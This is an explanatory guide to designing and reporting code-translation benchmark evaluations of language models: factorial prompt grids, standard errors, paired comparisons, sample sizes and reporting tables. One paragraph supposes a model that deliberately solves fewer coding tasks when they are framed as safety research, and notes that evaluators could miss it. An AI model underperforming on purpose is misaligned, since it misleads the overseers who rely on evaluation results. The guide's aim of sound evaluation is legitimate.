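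The Code's glossary also lists controlling for confounding variables and varying prompt strength as ways to show that an evaluation is sound. Evaluation teams must have the resources to find and fix software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower results. One such bug is an extraction script that throws away correct answers.

Under the Code, developers do not need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A prompt that suited the reference model better could make a more capable model appear to meet this condition. The Code reduces this risk by applying its evaluation requirements to these benchmarks too and by requiring developers to leave a safety margin for measurement errors.

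Many developers have also adopted frontier safety policies, which set out how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report doing with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in Anthropic's cyber evaluations and results from five attempts in the company's evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both give the model more chance to succeed, but neither involves searching for a better prompt.

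A better prompt may not help if the model can do a task but does not try. Suppose a model solves fewer coding tasks when the prompt presents them as safety research than when it presents equally hard tasks as capabilities research. The gap would suggest that the model was less willing, not less able, but an evaluator who saw only the lower score could not tell which. Running the same tasks with several stated purposes would help reveal such gaps, but it would miss a model that underperformed under all of them.

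## How to design and report a translation evaluation

The choice of prompt can change which model scores higher, so an evaluation should use a factorial design, running every model with every prompt on the same programs. A useful version for code translation combines three prompt types (direct, explain-first and description-only) with either no examples or four, which makes six prompts. Testing five models then takes 30 benchmark runs.

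Published studies usually leave gaps in this grid. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran only 16 of the 32 possible combinations of their eight models and four prompts. Tai and colleagues included one example in every explain-first prompt but none in their description-only prompts. With a complete grid, the evaluator can calculate the effect of explaining from two runs with the same examples, and again from two runs with none.

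### Writing and choosing the prompts

Prompts being compared should differ only in the feature under test. If the direct prompt assigns the model a role, states the function signature and asks for a marked code block, the explain-first prompt should do the same. Both should use the same solved programs as examples, with an explanation added to each in the explain-first prompt.

Including a second wording of the direct prompt also helps. If rewording the prompt changes the score by three points, a three-point gain from explaining is weak evidence that explanations help.

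The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using three separate sets of items to keep prompt tuning apart from the final score: two to five items for a first look at the outputs, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 161 programs, that would leave only 32 to 48 for the final score, too few to detect most prompt effects. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more.

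A translation evaluator can avoid this problem by tuning prompts on one collection, such as MBPP, and testing them on another, such as HumanEval. If the tuning and test sets come from the same collection, all translations of a program belong in the same set. Otherwise, the evaluator might tune a prompt on the Python-to-Java version of a program and then test that prompt on the Python-to-Racket version.

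Before the final run, the evaluator should write down the prompts, the programs and the main comparison. This is called preregistration, and it prevents the evaluator from choosing afterwards whichever comparison looks best.

### Settings, budgets and records

Every prompt should run at the same temperature. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because a provider processes requests in batches. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the score itself. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across them from one third to one. Its average score is 67%. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier answer, which is right for three quarters of the questions, so it scores 75%.

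Each prompt should also get the same number of attempts, the same reasoning effort, and the same token limit, set high enough for the longest explanation. The prompts will still use different numbers of tokens, so the evaluator should record how many each one used, including hidden reasoning tokens. If explaining first doubles token use, a user who can test translations may want to compare one explain-first attempt with two direct attempts.

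The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Providers may compress the same model's parameters differently or allow different input lengths, and they can change these settings without notice. If an evaluator runs all the direct prompts one month and all the explain-first prompts the next, such a change could look like an effect of the prompt. Mixing both kinds of prompt within each session avoids this.

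The evaluator should save the model version, provider, prompt template, settings and evaluation code version along with the raw outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final test, and starting with small runs to catch errors before the full evaluation.

### Whether a ten-point gain could be chance

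In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the short explanation raised GPT-3.5's Racket score from 31.3% to 41.3% on 161 programs. A different set of 161 programs would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such set to another. For a share p of n programs, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 3.65 percentage points for the direct prompt and 3.88 for the explain-first prompt. If the two scores came from separate, independent sets of programs, the standard error of the difference would be

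√(3.65² + 3.88²) ≈ 5.3 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it would run from about −0.4 to 20.4 points. On this calculation, the interval just includes zero, so the data do not rule out the possibility of no effect.

The 5.3 points are an upper limit for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that each program scores either zero or one, but Tang and colleagues averaged 20 attempts per program, so many scores fall in between and vary less. Second, they tested both prompts on the same programs, and programs that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the other.

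A paired comparison uses this overlap by calculating the difference between the prompts for each program and then averaging the differences. Suppose each prompt gets one attempt per program, and the direct prompt solves 50 of the 161 programs while the explain-first prompt solves 66. If the explain-first prompt gains 24 programs and loses 8, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points. If it gains 48 and loses 32, the net gain is still 16 programs, but the standard error is 5.5 points. For the same net gain, chance is a less likely explanation when the prompts disagree on fewer programs.

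Miller gives a formula for the paired standard error when r is the correlation between the two sets of program scores:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If r were 0.5 for Racket, the standard error would fall from 5.3 to about 3.8 points, and the interval would run from 2.6 to 17.4. The gain would then be hard to attribute to chance. Calculating the true correlation requires the results for each program, which is a good reason to publish them alongside the averages.

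The same method works for the interaction between model and prompt. For each program, the evaluator subtracts one model's change from the other's, then averages the results. If each model's change has a standard error of 3.8 points and the two changes are unrelated, the interaction has a standard error of 5.4 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single model's change would then take about twice as many programs.

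### Repeated attempts and related programs

Tang and colleagues drew 20 translations of each program, or 3,220 per prompt for Racket. The correct method is to average the 20 attempts into one score per program and calculate the standard error from the 161 scores, because the 20 translations of one program provide information only about that program. Treating the translations as 3,220 independent programs would wrongly shrink the standard error from 5.3 points to 1.2.

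Extra attempts have diminishing returns because they reduce the noise from the model's random choices but not the noise from the choice of programs. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one attempt, four attempts halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds.

Translating one program into several languages creates a similar problem. Tang and colleagues' average over 18 target languages uses nearly the same Python programs each time, so it has far fewer than 18 × 161 independent results. Miller found a comparable case in MGSM, a set of 250 math questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the versions of each question raised it to 1.62. For translation, the evaluator can average each program's results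 across languages and then calculate the standard error from those averages.

### How many programs an evaluation needs

Before paying for a run, an evaluator can estimate the smallest difference the run is likely to detect. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for a paired comparison of two prompts that would detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. The values come from Miller's formula, assuming that success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and have a correlation of 0.5 between the prompts.

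| Attempts per program | 161 programs | 400 programs | 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

An evaluation with 161 programs would often miss a gain of 5.6 points, the average effect of short explanations on GPT-3.5, even with 20 attempts at each program. Adding programs is also a better use of money than repeating attempts, because one attempt at each of 400 programs detects the same difference as four attempts at each of 161, with 400 translations per prompt instead of 644.

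Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for a variance that should be 1/12 under the stated assumptions, and correcting this lowers the number to about 727. Both figures ignore noise from the model's random choices, so an evaluation with one attempt per question would need many more questions.

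### Estimating results for many wordings

A factorial design can handle six prompts, but not 100 rewordings of each. For this problem, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates how scores are distributed over the whole set of prompts. FormatSpread searches only for the best and worst layouts.

The simplest version gives each prompt a quality θ and each problem a difficulty β, and assumes that

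probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

For example, a prompt with quality 1 would succeed on a program of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time, and on one of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. A prompt with quality 0 would succeed on the same programs about 50% and 12% of the time. Educational testing uses the same formula, called the Rasch model, with students in place of prompts.

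The evaluator runs only a small sample of the prompt–problem combinations, chosen so that each prompt and each problem appears about equally often. From these results, PromptEval estimates each prompt's quality and each problem's difficulty, then uses the estimates to predict the results of the combinations that were not run. It combines the observed and predicted results into a score for each prompt. More advanced versions also use features of the prompt's text, such as line breaks and colons, so that results for one prompt improve the estimates for similar ones.

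On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompts using as much computation as two single-prompt evaluations. About 200 results were enough to estimate the median, but the extremes needed more. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as a model's typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get.

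They also ran the full grid for 15 open models on MMLU. The prompt made fairly little difference to scores averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average under every prompt. Within a single subject, most models scored around 10 points higher on average with their best prompt than with their worst. A benchmark for one pair of programming languages is probably more like a single subject than the whole test.

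The Rasch model assumes that the same problems are hard under every prompt. This is doubtful for code translation, where Songqiang Chen and colleagues found that direct and pseudocode prompts tend to fail on different programs. PromptEval is therefore better suited to comparing rewordings of one prompt type than to comparing types, and nobody appears to have tested it on code translation. Maia Polo and colleagues also leave open how to choose the set of prompts, and that choice can matter more than how precisely the evaluator measures performance across the set.

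The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a related approach in a 2026 report, AI 800-3. NIST applied generalized linear mixed models, a broader family of statistical models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. These methods estimate each question's difficulty and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. An evaluator with a full grid could include the prompt, and its interaction with the model, among those sources.

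### What to report

Readers need enough information to repeat the evaluation and to see how far the result depends on the prompt.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs and any compression of the parameters |
| Programs | Dataset version, excluded programs, and which programs served for tuning and for testing |
| Prompts | Full text of every template and worked example, including roles and function signatures, and the prompts tried and dropped |
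| Generation | Temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning effort, attempts per program, token limit and stop sequences |
| Scoring | Extraction code, tests, and the shares of outputs with no extractable code or cut off by the limit |
| Results | Score and standard error for every model and prompt, the mean and range, paired differences and the interaction |
| Cost | Input, visible output and hidden reasoning tokens, with the price and time |

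Kowalczuk and colleagues show how specifically settings can be reported. They give the temperature, say that the model could choose only among the 50 most likely tokens, with further limits on unlikely ones, and note that they compressed the models to about 5.5 bits per parameter.

The next table shows how the main results might look. All the numbers are invented. Two models each translate 400 programs four times. Standard errors are in parentheses.

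| Prompt | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | A − B (points) | No code extracted, A / B | Cost per 100 programs, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 62.0 (2.1) | 66.0 (2.0) | −4.0 (1.9) | 6.0% / 2.0% | $0.40 / $0.20 |
| Explain-first, no examples | 68.0 (2.0) | 65.0 (2.1) | +3.0 (1.8) | 3.0% / 4.5% | $0.60 / $0.31 |
| Direct, four examples | 71.0 (1.9) | 69.0 (2.0) | +2.0 (1.8) | 0.5% / 0.5% | $0.70 / $0.35 |
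| Explain-first, four examples | 71.0 (1.9) | 68.0 (2.0) | +3.0 (1.8) | 1.0% / 1.5% | $0.95 / $0.49 |
| Mean | 68.0 (1.8) | 67.0 (1.8) | +1.0 (1.4) | | |
| Range | 62.0–71.0 | 65.0–69.0 | −4.0 to +3.0 | | |

A benchmark that used only the first prompt would put model B ahead by four points. Much of this lead comes from B's higher extraction rate. Among outputs with extractable code, A's accuracy is 62.0 / 0.94 = 66.0% and B's is 66.0 / 0.98 = 67.3%, a gap of 1.4 points before rounding.

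Without examples, explaining first raises A's score by six points and lowers B's by one, an interaction of seven points. If the interaction's standard error is 2.3, its 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 11.5, so the prompt very likely affects the two models differently. With examples, the interaction is only one point. Averaged over the four prompts, A's lead is smaller than its standard error, so neither model is clearly better. A buyer might prefer B, which costs about half as much.

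### What published guidance asks for

Many benchmark papers report much less than this. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They warn that when the best models have similar scores, the gaps between them may be no larger than the effect of the prompt or incidental differences in procedure. In their own survey, they recorded each benchmark score with its dataset version and testing conditions where available, and avoided comparing numbers across papers whose procedures measured different things.

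Official guidance is still new. NIST announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until March 31. These voluntary guidelines cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide, published in July, builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the first draft.

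In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document every prompt change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and to report standard errors or confidence intervals with the final scores. But its tuning procedure ends with one configuration, which shows how well a model does with a tuned prompt but not how much the score would change with another prompt. An evaluator who follows the guide can also test a grid of prompts to measure this.

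A current leaderboard takes a similar approach. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests and gives each test's number of questions, number of repeats and scoring method. It also includes prompt templates, a code-extraction pattern and a version history, so readers can check much of the procedure. The number of repeats ranges from one to five, but the table of tests lists no alternative prompts. Repeats measure how much a model's results vary under the same prompt, so they cannot show whether another prompt would change the ranking.

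Some of the leaderboard's tests are also small. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models work on a computer's command line, has 66 tasks with three repeats each. The standard error of a score could be as large as six points, even if the same tasks were repeated many more times.

### A smaller design for limited budgets

Much of a single-prompt benchmark's cost may come from repeated attempts, so a benchmark can limit the cost of adding prompts by making fewer attempts with each. This weakens the main practical argument for using one prompt, which is that testing six can cost six times as much. Five models translating 161 programs 20 times each produce 16,100 translations. With six prompts and four attempts per program with each prompt, the total is 19,320, only 20% more. Under the assumptions in the table of detectable differences, the standard error of each score rises by about 17%. The cost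 rises by more than 20%, because explanations and examples add tokens, but by far less than sixfold.

A smaller design omits description-only translation and tests four prompts, direct and explain-first, each with and without examples. With one attempt per prompt at each of 400 programs, it requires 1,600 translations per model, about half of what Tang and colleagues used for a single prompt and language pair. This design would usually detect a nine-point effect of a prompt on one model, or a difference of about 13 points between a prompt's effects on two models. It would easily have detected the 27-point difference in effect between Open GPT4 8X7B and CodeGen, but would miss many smaller differences.

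An evaluator can include variation in prompt wording with almost no extra work by randomly assigning each program one of ten versions of the prompt, rather than running all ten on every program. Every model gets the same assignments. The score then estimates average performance across the ten wordings, but it provides little evidence about which one is best.

If the budget doesn't cover even four prompts, the best two are probably a plain direct prompt and a direct prompt with one checked example and the function signature. Missing information about the expected form of the answer caused some of the largest errors in earlier studies. If one model leads clearly under both prompts, the evaluator can stop. If the models are close or rank differently under the two prompts, the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on more programs and an explain-first prompt. The evaluator should set this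 rule before seeing any scores, because stopping as soon as a result looks good makes false findings more likely.

Testing several prompts is hardest to justify for whole repositories, where one translation can take an agent hours. An evaluator may be able to run the full benchmark with only one prompt. Trying other prompts on a few repositories can still reveal large problems, and the report should name the prompt used for the final score.
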